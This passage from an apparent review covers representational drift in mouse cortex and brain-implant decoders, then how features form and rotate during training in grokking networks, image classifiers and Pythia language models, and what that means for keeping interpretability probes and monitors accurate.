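Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, returned to these recordings to decode the mouse's position, speed and heading. They fitted a single decoder to data from many days. It was less accurate than a fresh decoder for each day, but more accurate than it would have been if the neurons had drifted at random. A direction can therefore work fairly well for weeks even when the best direction keeps moving, though finding it takes data from many days. To match the fresh decoders, the weights had to change by only about 12 to 25%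 per session, but working out those changes required knowing where the mouse really was.

### Smells without a fixed code

Drift was more severe in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) cemented electrodes to the skulls of mice and followed 379 neurons in six animals for 32 days. Every eight days, the mice smelled four or eight odours, seven times each. A linear classifier fitted on the first day was close to chance by the last. When it used only activity from the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff, its accuracy fell from 74% to 33%, where guessing would give 25%. Fitting the classifier on several earlier days didn't help, although it had in the parietal cortex.

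The responses of all the recorded neurons to an odour form a vector, like an activation in a network. The angle between an odour's vectors on different days grew by about 1.3 degrees per day and was heading for 90 degrees, where the two vectors have no similarity. Lifetime sparseness and population sparseness hardly changed, so someone who followed only these two indices would have missed the drift.

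Making an odour important to the mice didn't stabilize its representation either. The researchers paired one odour with an electric shock, and 16 days later the mice still tried to escape from it, but its representation had drifted about as fast as those of neutral odours. Representations of odours that the mice smelled every day drifted more slowly, by 0.4 degrees per day compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours. When the daily exposure stopped, the rate went back up to 1.0.

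Smell information may be more stable one step earlier, in the olfactory bulb. In *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb*, an imaging study of 126 neurons, a classifier's accuracy in awake mice fell from 52% to 33% over four weeks but stayed well above chance. Stability can also differ between concepts in the same area. Franco and Goard (2024) found in *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* that context and outcome remained readable for longer than the animal's choice of movement.

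### Why brain implants need recalibrating

A brain-computer interface lets a paralysed person move a cursor or a robotic arm by trying to move their own body. Electrodes in the motor cortex record neural activity, and a decoder converts it into a velocity for the cursor or arm. When drift makes the decoder inaccurate, the user has to stop and follow a series of prescribed targets, which serve as the labels for refitting the decoder.

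In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in one clinical trial participant over 73 sessions spanning five years. They scored decoders by R², the share of the variation in the intended movement that the decoder explains. R² is 1 for a perfect decoder, 0 for one that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse. The median R² was 0.39 within a session and 0.21 after one to two weeks.

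Changes in baseline firing cause part of the loss by pushing the cursor steadily in one direction. They are easy to correct, like a change that raises all of a probe's scores by the same amount. In one example, resetting the baseline raised the old decoder's R² from −0.21 to 0.23. The neurons' preferred directions of movement also change, and resetting the baseline doesn't correct this. In another example, a decoder with a corrected baseline still had an R² of −0.016, while a newly fitted one reached 0.53. The angle between two decoders' weights was typically 41 degrees when both were fitted in the same session, because of noise in the fitting, and 71 degrees when they were fitted one to two weeks apart.

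### Realigning the activity and keeping the decoder

Instead of refitting the decoder, researchers can transform the new activity to resemble the old. This can work because the activity of neurons in the motor cortex is correlated. During a simple task, most of their shared activity lies along a few directions, and each neuron's activity reflects some mixture of them. Electrodes that pick up different neurons on a later day may therefore record different mixtures of the same underlying signals.

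Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, tested this on six monkeys that moved a handle from a central point to one of several targets. Some of the recordings were two years apart. For each day, the researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the recorded activity varied most, keeping ten for the primary motor cortex. This reduces the activity on the two days to L₁ and L₂, each with ten rows and a column for each moment. Canonical correlation analysis then finds matrices A₁ and A₂ that make each row of A₁L₁ correlate as strongly as possible with the same row of A₂L₂. The new activity can then be written in the old coordinates as

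L₂′ = A₁⁻¹ A₂ L₂,

and a decoder fitted on L₁ can read L₂′.

In one monkey, alignment raised the similarity between days from 38% to 93% of the similarity within a day. The researchers also used activity from the premotor cortex, where movements are planned, to predict which target a monkey was about to reach for. In their worked example, a classifier was right 73% of the time on the day it was fitted. On another day, it was right 23% of the time without alignment and 54% with it. On average, aligned classifiers came closer to same-day accuracy than in this example.

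The method still needs some information about the task. Canonical correlation compares the two days moment by moment, so the trials must have the same start, end and length, according to *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* (2023). When people use a computer at home, their movements don't divide into matching trials.

Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, avoided this requirement by aligning the electrodes' roles instead of their activity over time. Factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, describes each electrode by how strongly it expresses each shared signal. These descriptions form a matrix with one row per electrode, E₁ on the old day and E₂ on the new one. The axes are arbitrary, so the two matrices can differ by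 a rotation even if nothing in the brain has changed. The method looks for the rotation Q that makes

‖E₁ − E₂Q‖²

as small as possible over the electrodes that seem to have stayed the same.

Suppose two stable electrodes had the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the old day and have (0, 1) and (−1, 0) on the new one. A single quarter turn brings both back to their old values. Suppose also that a third electrode now records a different neuron, with the row (0, 2). The same turn changes this row to (2, 0), so the new neuron carries the first signal at twice the strength of the first electrode. The old decoder can now use the new neuron without anyone having to ask the user to make a known movement.

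Degenhart and colleagues tested the method on monkeys controlling a cursor while the researchers imposed abrupt changes in the recordings. The monkeys regained good control, sometimes better than after refitting with labels. In one example from the human recordings, Wilson and colleagues used the same approach to raise an old decoder's R² from 0.21 to 0.46. Across pairs of sessions that weren't too different, the approach reached about 90% of the accuracy of refitting with labels, compared with 78% for resetting the baseline alone.

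### Repairs that go wrong over time

Alignment fails when too much has changed. Wilson and colleagues compared several methods, including one that uses a neural network to make nonlinear corrections, and all of them broke down when the decoder's direction had rotated by about 90 degrees. Aligning each day to the day before keeps each correction small, but errors build up. The researchers simulated 60 days of drift with a user who adjusted to the cursor's movements. By the end, reaching a target took 9.6 seconds with the original decoder and 1.5 seconds with one refitted daily using labels. With the last day aligned directly to the first, it still took 8.6 seconds. With a chain of daily alignments, it took about twice as long as with daily refitting, and in some simulated runs the cursor was uncontrollable. More data didn't remove the accumulated errors, because each new alignment relied on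 the previous one being correct.

The paper's own method avoids the need for labelled data by guessing the labels. It uses the cursor's path to estimate where the user was probably trying to go and how certain that estimate is, then refits the decoder to these guesses. In the simulation, it did as well as refitting with real labels. The human participant then used it for a month without any labelled recalibration, and it consistently beat both the alignment method and a fixed decoder. The method depends on the user seeing the cursor go off course and steering it back, so that even a poor decoder's output gives evidence of the intended target. A safety monitor lacks this feedback, because a language model doesn't adjust its activity to correct the monitor's output.

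The month of testing also showed that drift doesn't always accumulate. The fixed decoder took 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but 3.6 on day 28, apparently because the activity had moved back towards its original pattern.

### How much of the drift is real

A decoder can also fail because the recording has changed or because the animal behaves slightly differently. Implanted electrodes shift and deteriorate, and Gallego and colleagues attribute much of the change they saw to electrodes picking up different neurons. The decline of implant decoders is therefore weak evidence that the brain's code drifts. Successful alignment doesn't show whether the brain or the recording changed, because canonical correlation would correct a linear change in the brain just as well as a change in which neurons the electrodes sample.

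The indicators used for calcium imaging bind calcium that neurons need for plasticity, and might harm the cells over time, according to *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* (2017). Electrodes avoid this, but researchers who record only occasionally can lose track of which neuron is which. In *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system* (2022), Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues recorded continuously from rats for several weeks as the animals made learned and innate movements. The activity of single neurons in the motor cortex and the striatum, a deeper region involved in movement, stayed stable. Changes in the rats' behaviour could explain the little drift they found.

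The mouse experiments hold up fairly well against these objections. Driscoll and colleagues modelled each neuron's activity from the mouse's running, position and other behaviour. A model fitted on one day failed weeks later, although the mice were behaving much as before. Schoonover and colleagues found that the shape of a neuron's electrical signal hardly changed over 32 days. Their more convincing evidence is that responses to familiar odours drifted less than half as fast as responses to unfamiliar ones in the same neurons during the same sessions, whereas losing track of neurons would have affected both.

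Drift is probably real but varies a lot between brain areas, with little of it in the motor system. Still, it isn't confined to one or two unusual areas. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (Peters, Hope and colleagues, 2026) tracked more than 110,000 neurons over 47 days in mice running a maze and found drift in all four recorded cortical regions, including the motor cortex.

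### What has to stay the same

The mice in the maze kept turning correctly while decoders of their turns got worse, so a stable concept doesn't guarantee a stable readout. Repairing an old decoder without new labels depends on the relations among the signals surviving, which they seem to do for imagined movements. In *Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold*, Natraj, Seko and colleagues recorded from the surface of the human brain and found that the distances between the representations of different movements stayed stable even as the representations drifted as a group.

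The smell experiment is a counterexample. Schoonover and colleagues found that the pattern of similarities between responses to different odours also changed over the weeks. A rotation preserves the angles between vectors, so no rotation could have restored the old code. Comparing these similarities across two recordings is a quick way to check whether a rotation could work.

Stable relations between activity patterns may still not be enough to realign a decoder. If the brain represents eight evenly spaced targets as eight evenly spaced points on a circle, turning the circle by 45 degrees gives exactly the same shape. An alignment based on shape alone could then send the cursor to the neighbouring target every time. To rule this out, the alignment also needs some points known to correspond, such as a few unchanged electrodes or matching trials. With language models, researchers can get these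 easily by running the same prompts through both checkpoints.

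## Two small cases: modular addition and class-selective neurons

Some of the most detailed studies of how localization changes during training use networks much smaller than today's language models. In a network that learns modular addition, the representation of the sum becomes concentrated late in training. In some image classifiers, neurons that respond mainly to one class of image are most selective very early in training.

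### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, the sum of 60 and 70 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It had 512 MLP neurons and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, it got nearly all of those right too. Power and colleagues had reported this delayed generalization in 2022 and named it grokking.

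The researchers worked out how the finished network adds. It treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. For a frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It combines the two inputs using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

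With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one, so the network adds the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer to 60 + 70 and two wrong ones would score as follows.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
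| 9 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Any pattern across the 113 numbers can be written as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies. In this description, called the Fourier basis, the finished network is sparse because it uses only five of the 56 frequencies. The network is also localized to a few directions, since its MLP neurons represent the sum of the two inputs along ten directions, two for each frequency. When the researchers kept only those ten directions, the network's loss (a measure of its error) fell by half. When they removed the ten and kept everything else, the loss was worse than for random guessing. But the sum isn't localized to a few neurons. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explains most of the activity, and 44 neurons share frequency 14.

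### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

To find out when this algorithm appeared, the researchers tracked two losses over training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those five are removed. Memorized answers should be spread across many frequencies, so a network that relies on them should have high restricted loss and low excluded loss. The researchers also tracked the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is high when a few frequencies have most of the weight.

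They divided training into three phases. During memorization, which lasted until epoch 1,400, the network fitted the training pairs without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was switching to the new algorithm, although its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the test loss suddenly dropped and the Gini coefficient rose sharply.

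Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, causes the cleanup. The wave-based algorithm fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorization does, so once it works well, weight decay removes the memorized solution. Without weight decay or some other regularization (a pressure towards simpler solutions), the network never generalized. The change can also reverse. Barez and colleagues report that Varma and colleagues predicted and then observed "ungrokking", in which a network that continues training on too little data loses its ability to generalize.

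The sharp rise in sparseness therefore came after the network had largely learned the algorithm. Someone watching only for sparseness or better test results would have noticed this learning thousands of epochs late.

A network can also learn the algorithm without becoming so sparse. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. These networks generalized and used a version of the same algorithm, but the Gini coefficient of their input weights was only 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the networks with weight decay. The dropout networks may have needed more training to become sparse, or dropout may have favoured redundancy. Another kind of regularization, which pushes many individual weights to zero, never produced grokking. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this made the networks sparser across neurons and therefore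 less sparse across frequencies.

### Measures that depend on the finished network

The researchers could follow the algorithm as it formed because they had already learned from the finished network which five frequencies to look at. Barez and colleagues write that researchers usually build progress measures this way, first analysing the completed mechanism and then applying what they have learned to earlier checkpoints. Someone monitoring the same network during its first run would not have known which frequencies to look at.

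A list of frequencies from one run doesn't work on another, either. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random seed. Each used three or four frequencies, and two of the networks shared none with the original network's five. Restricted loss computed with the old list could have stayed high for those two even after they had learned to add.

The Gini coefficient and one variant of excluded loss don't need a list of the key frequencies. The variant removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest resulting loss, and the researchers found that it gave broadly similar curves. But both measures assume that the network works with waves, which the researchers had to establish by studying a trained network. For a concept like "this request is harmful", there is no comparable set of candidates to test.

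Researchers can sometimes use knowledge of the task instead of knowledge of the finished network. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) computes restricted and excluded loss for a task whose correct rule is a checkerboard pattern on a 48 × 48 grid. The researchers know this rule before training, so at any checkpoint they can isolate the part of the output that matches it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that reveal hidden progress without task-specific analysis, but they give less information about what the network has learned.

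None of this predicts when the test loss will drop. Nanda and colleagues' five networks had all finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but they went through the later phases at different times, and the researchers write that they can't predict the timing in advance. Course notes from Bau Lab state that the measures could have predicted grokking 2,000 epochs early, a stronger claim than the original paper makes. A simpler signal has had some success. According to *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), in 2023 Notsawo and colleagues predicted grokking from the spectrum of the training loss early in training.

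### Why a neuron ends up with one frequency

Later work suggests that the starting weights largely determine which frequency each neuron learns. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, a task with 11 possible frequencies. At the start, each neuron's weights are a random mixture of all 11. The frequencies grow side by side, but those that start out strong and whose phases in the neuron's input and output weights are well aligned grow faster. The leading frequency's advantage increases until it dominates the neuron.

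In principle, one could therefore predict a neuron's frequency from its starting weights. The researchers proved this for small starting weights and a simplified activation function. For networks that train on only part of the data and grok, they describe the early stage of training as a "perturbed" version of the same competition.

They also used a measure of concentration that doesn't require knowing the winning frequency. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the strengths of the waves in a neuron's weights, the inverse participation ratio is

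IPR = Σ vᵢ⁴ / (Σ vᵢ²)².

The concentration measure is 1 if a single wave has all the strength and 1/4 if four waves share it equally. In the grokking experiment, each neuron first became a noisy mixture of frequencies with one dominant, and weight decay then pruned the others. The test loss fell sharply during this pruning, until about step 10,000, and then more slowly.

Individual neurons can specialize even when the network as a whole does not. When He and colleagues trained on all the pairs, almost every neuron had a single frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11. Nanda and colleagues' network used only five of its 56 frequencies. Whether training narrows the set of frequencies therefore depends on the network and the training setup, even for nearly the same task.

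These explanations start from the Fourier basis. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) addresses why training leads to waves at all, and traces them to statistical regularities in the training data. Researchers could in principle use this kind of explanation to work out where to look before training begins, but modular addition is unusually easy to analyse.

### Neurons that respond to one class

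Research on image classifiers has often concentrated on single neurons. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly a neuron prefers one class of image:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for one breed of dog and 0.1 for all other classes has a selectivity of 0.8, while one that is equally active for every class has a selectivity of 0. The index can miss useful neurons, because a neuron with a little information about many classes also scores low. In most image networks, a "neuron" here is a whole channel, which applies the same filter across the image.

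The researchers then tested whether selective neurons matter more than others. They ablated neurons, which means fixing their activity at zero, and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating a more selective neuron tended to do less damage.

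They also ablated growing numbers of neurons in random order at different points in training. The digit network became more fragile when it began to overfit, as its training and test losses moved apart. The researchers had reasoned that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so losing any one neuron is more likely to do harm. By that reasoning, greater fragility would mean that the solution is spread over more neurons, which is consistent with memorization in the addition network.

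Ablation can miss a job that several neurons share, and it can't show whether the network needed selective neurons in order to learn. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity during training instead, by minimizing

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Reducing it to 0.12 left accuracy about the same as with no intervention. On CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 changed accuracy by only about 2%. Encouraging selectivity was much more harmful, and at one setting accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

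To check that selectivity hadn't just moved from single neurons to combinations of neurons, the researchers searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

### An early peak in selectivity

These results did not explain why networks develop selective neurons at all. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for an answer in the first epochs. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet for 90 epochs and measured selectivity after each epoch. Selectivity rose steeply in all four of the network's successive modules within the first 2,000 batches, about a fifth of the first epoch. In the first three modules it dropped within about five epochs and then levelled off, but in the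 last module, next to the output, it stayed high.

To see when the selective neurons mattered, the researchers repeated the ablation test at different epochs. They switched off more and more neurons in one module at a time, starting with the most selective. As a control, they did the same in random order. They rescaled accuracy to compare epochs, and summarized each test by the area under its accuracy curve. A small area means accuracy dropped quickly as neurons were switched off.

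In the first and third modules, removing selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later. The second module showed this less clearly. Removing random neurons did roughly equal damage throughout training, and in these three modules it always did more damage than removing the most selective neurons. In the last module, however, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

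Suppressing selectivity gave clearer evidence that the early peak is useful. The researchers applied Leavitt and Morcos's method to the first three modules with α = −20. When they did this from the start of training, accuracy suffered and didn't recover while the suppression continued, but if they stopped after four epochs, it recovered by epoch 20. When they began at epoch 5, or even at epoch 1, the network did almost as well as usual, so the sensitive period seems to be the first epoch. Weak suppression (α = −1) made little difference whenever it began, and encouraging more selectivity in the early epochs didn't help.

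Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons begin as shortcuts. In the first epochs, activity in the early modules closely resembles activity in the last one. ResNets also have connections that skip layers, so later layers could directly use a rough class signal from an early layer. As the layers specialize, the early ones would no longer need to provide this signal. Similarity between modules and selectivity fall at around the same time, but the experiment doesn't show that one causes the other. The early peak may also depend on network size, since in the smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 the rise appeared only in the last two modules.

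### Removing the images most important to a concept

The location of a concept might depend on which training examples the network sees. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, tested this with 20 copies of ResNet-18, trained on a tenth of ImageNet, or about 128,000 images. They fitted linear probes for two concepts, snakes and the boundary between a finely detailed region and a smooth one. They then used the TRAK method to estimate how much each training image contributed to the probes' predictions. They deleted the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most important images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes.

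The new probes were as accurate as the old ones for both concepts, including sparse probes, which could use only a limited number of neurons. The researchers concluded that removing even 10,000 images changed neither where the concepts were located in the network nor how sparse a probe could be. Both concepts seem to come from a broad range of images rather than a few special ones.

The evidence about location is weaker than this suggests. In the retrained networks, the researchers probed only the third of four groups of layers, so they couldn't tell whether a concept had become easier to read elsewhere. The probes for detailed and smooth regions had only 20 test images, so each image changed the accuracy by five percentage points. The importance scores were fairly similar across images, so losing the top 10,000 may not have mattered much. Because the experiment compared finished networks,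 it can't show whether a concept moved during training.

The researchers didn't compare the probes' directions because a concept could be equally easy to read from the same layer in separately trained networks but have a different direction in each. Similarly, the addition networks all used waves, but at different frequencies.

### Late in one case, early in the other

In the addition network, weight decay sharpens the representation at the end of training by removing the remnants of an earlier solution. In ResNet-50, the early and middle layers at first rely on a crude signal about the image's class, then rely on it less. The measurements also differ, since the addition experiment tracks concentration in frequencies and the image experiment tracks the selectivity of single neurons. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither supports a general rule about when concepts localize.

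The two cases would also cause different problems for a monitor. A tool fitted to the addition network during memorization would miss the frequencies that matter later. A tool that relied on the most selective neurons in the early layers of ResNet-50 after one epoch would probably get a weaker signal a few epochs later. Neither team tested this directly, and average selectivity doesn't show whether individual neurons keep the same preferred class.

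The late cleanup may be less relevant to language models, because it depends on repeating a small data set. When Nanda and colleagues trained on at least 60% of the pairs, the network generalized immediately. When they trained another network on a constant supply of new five-digit sums, it still improved in sudden steps, but its training and test losses fell together. Developers usually train language models on far more varied data, with much less repetition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a clean mechanism for modular addition doesn't imply that language or reasoning works similarly. The paper recommends saving checkpoints throughout training and measuring internal changes alongside the loss.

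## How features appear and rotate during the training of Pythia

Pythia is a family of language models that EleutherAI, a research group, released in 2023 for studying how such models develop during training. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and their names give their size, so Pythia-160M has 160 million. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, saved before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step updates the weights once, using about two million tokens of text. Researchers understand Pythia's computations less completely than those of the network that learned modular addition, so they mostly follow its development through dictionaries of features.

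### One dictionary for 32 checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a single crosscoder on 32 of the checkpoints. They used all 20 from before step 10,000, to capture early changes in detail, and 12 from the rest of training. The activations came from a middle layer (layer 6 in Pythia-160M and layer 16 in Pythia-6.9B). Their largest dictionary had 98,304 features for activations of 768 numbers.

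The crosscoder has one list of feature activities, z, for all the checkpoints, and its training minimizes

loss = Σₜ ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(zᵢ ‖dᵢₜ‖)

Here hₜ is the activation at checkpoint t and ĥₜ is its reconstruction. The vector dᵢₜ is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t, and its length ‖dᵢₜ‖ is the decoder norm. Ω is a penalty that grows with a feature's contribution but levels off for large contributions, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

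Since zᵢ is the same for every checkpoint, a feature's strength can differ between checkpoints only if its decoder norm does. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activity of 2 on the word "keys". With a decoder norm of 1.5 at the last checkpoint, it adds a vector of length 3 to the reconstruction there. With a norm of 0.05 at step 512, it adds a vector of length 0.1. If the model doesn't yet represent plurals at step 512, anything the feature adds there makes the reconstruction worse and increases the penalty, so training pushes that norm towards zero.

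Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation with linear probes. For each feature, they fitted a probe at every checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations alone whether the feature was active. The probe's error and the decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.867 across checkpoints. A high decoder norm usually means a linear probe can read the feature well, as a monitor would need to. But the labels came from the crosscoder itself, so this check can't establish that its features are the ones the model uses.

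### The turning point near step 1,000

Some features exist before training begins. They mostly respond to particular tokens, which even a random network can distinguish because each token enters it as a different vector. These initialization features suddenly weaken and recover around step 128, then gradually fade. Most other features, which the researchers call emergent features, begin to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Some appear abruptly and others grow slowly, and they peak at many different times.

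The directions of emergent features also change around step 1,000. On average, a feature's direction before this step is nearly orthogonal to its direction afterwards. This makes the two about as unrelated as random directions, which in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude. Features rotate more slowly after step 1,000, and their directions at the end of training still noticeably resemble those just after that step.

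The sharp break could mostly reflect new features appearing, rather than existing concepts turning by 90 degrees. An emergent feature has a very small decoder norm before step 1,000, so its early direction may be little more than noise. The slower rotation afterwards is better evidence that concepts move, because by then the features are strong enough to have a meaningful direction.

Most emergent features were present at over 60% of the 32 checkpoints, where Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present if its decoder norm was above 0.3. The checkpoints are unevenly spaced, with 11 of them before step 1,000. A feature that never fades is therefore present at 21 checkpoints (66%) if it forms at step 1,000, but at only 12 (38%) if it forms at step 14,000. The 60% figure suggests that most emergent features form soon after the turning point and remain for nearly all of the rest of training.

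Features that peak later tend to be more complex, but the tendency is weak. The researchers had a language model rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme uniting varied contexts). The correlation between complexity and peak time was 0.309, so timing accounts for less than 10% of the variation in complexity. Some kinds of feature show a clearer order. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction features help the model continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "Novak" after "Ms" if "Ms Novak" appeared earlier in the text.

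### What might cause the turning point

The model's loss falls rapidly before step 1,000, even though few features have formed by then. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model first learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow it. Early in training, the model's predictions come to match both statistics, and its loss approaches the lowest value a model could reach using them alone. To improve further, it would have to learn features of the wider context. The timing supports this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by changing how the model trains.

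*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a change at about the same time in the weights of the readout, the matrix that converts the last layer's activation into a score for each possible next token. The study fitted a crosscoder to these weights at 32 checkpoints, without using any activations. In all three Pythia models studied, the readout changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600.

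This window includes step 1,430, when Pythia's warmup ends. The turning point might therefore have been a side effect of warmup, the initial period in which developers gradually increase the learning rate (the size of each weight update). To test this, He and colleagues trained small models with 31 million parameters. Halving the warmup didn't change when the readout's features typically peaked, but raising the readout's own learning rate made them peak earlier. They trained each model only once, so this is weak evidence against warmup as the cause, and it applies only to the readout, not the middle layers.

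The same study shows that a probe can read some concepts before the turning point. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe on the final hidden state classified the subject of phrases like "The keys to the cabinet" as singular or plural with almost perfect accuracy, while the model was still at chance when choosing between "is" and "are". A probe can therefore detect a concept before it shows in the model's behaviour.

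### How much of the space the features occupy

To measure how much features overlap, Ge and colleagues used a quantity called feature dimensionality. At a given checkpoint, it is

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²,

where d̂ᵢ is the direction dᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature orthogonal to every other has a dimensionality of 1. Two features of equal strength that share a direction have 1/2 each. Three equally strong features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have

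1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3

each. They add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. The total over all features can't exceed the number of dimensions in the activation space, and it falls below that when features crowd into some directions and leave others unused.

In both Pythia models, the total dimensionality fell and then rose around the turning point. In Pythia-160M, it ended at about 70% of the available dimensions. The researchers suggest that the initialization features are compressed to make room for the emergent ones. A feature with a decoder norm near zero adds almost nothing to the total, so part of the rise may simply come from features growing stronger.

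As the features form, they therefore occupy more of the space as a group, even though each one becomes easier to read along its own direction. This counts as concentration for a single concept but not for the representation as a whole. Effective rank measures how spread out the whole representation is without needing a dictionary.

### Features that rotate after their meaning has settled

An earlier method, SAE-Track, follows features with ordinary sparse autoencoders. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on the first checkpoint, then started each later checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one's weights. As a result, a dictionary entry tends to keep its meaning from one checkpoint to the next. In one example with Pythia-410M, they trained the first autoencoder on 300 million tokens and most of the later ones on 15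 million.

Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level features, which respond to one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to related tokens. One concept-level feature, for user authentication, responds to both "authentication" and the code fragment "getRole()". A feature's meaning can change during training. One feature at first responded to the word "firm" in any sense, including "a firm threat" and "landscape design firm". By the end of training, its strongest responses were all to "firm" meaning a company.

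To see how quickly features form, the researchers took the 25 inputs that activated each feature most at the final checkpoint and ran them through the earlier ones. At each checkpoint, they calculated

M = (average similarity of these inputs' activations) − (average similarity of random inputs' activations).

If the chosen inputs have an average cosine similarity of 0.7 and random inputs have 0.3, M is 0.4. Token-level features scored high from the start, while concept-level features started lower and mostly rose gradually. The gradual rise is compatible with a turning point at step 1,000, because many features could begin to form at about the same time and take different amounts of time to finish. But as with the key frequencies in modular addition, someone watching the first training run could not have used this measure, because the inputs are chosen using the finished model.

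The researchers also compared each feature's direction with its final direction. The similarity was low at first, rose quickly in the middle of training and levelled off late. Many directions kept moving after the feature had acquired its final meaning. A monitor that relies on a fixed direction could therefore become outdated while the model still represents the concept and the same inputs still activate the feature. Those inputs could then be used to refit the monitor.

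*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that some features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M keep much the same meaning while their directions change. The study trained a separate autoencoder at each of seven checkpoints, then matched features that were active on the same tokens. Around 50 features in each model persisted through most of training. At step 1,000, these features already responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were little closer to their final directions than random directions would be.

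When the researchers put the step-1,000 directions of these features back into the final Pythia-160M, its prediction loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the features (0.90 nats). But most of the effect of removal came from features for things like broken characters. Removing only the features with clearer meanings had almost no effect, so the result may not extend to concepts that a monitor would look for.

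The way the researchers selected these features also weakens the evidence that meaning settles before direction. They chose features whose responses stayed similar across checkpoints, so it isn't surprising that those responses were stable early. Some of the difference in direction could also come from the autoencoders rather than the model. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared autoencoders trained with different random seeds and found that only about 20% of features in one layer had a close match in the other autoencoder's dictionary, even after training on 200 million activations. Fewer matched after less training. But random differences between autoencoders wouldn't explain why the directions in Pythia became steadily more like the final ones during training.

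### From token detectors to abstract features

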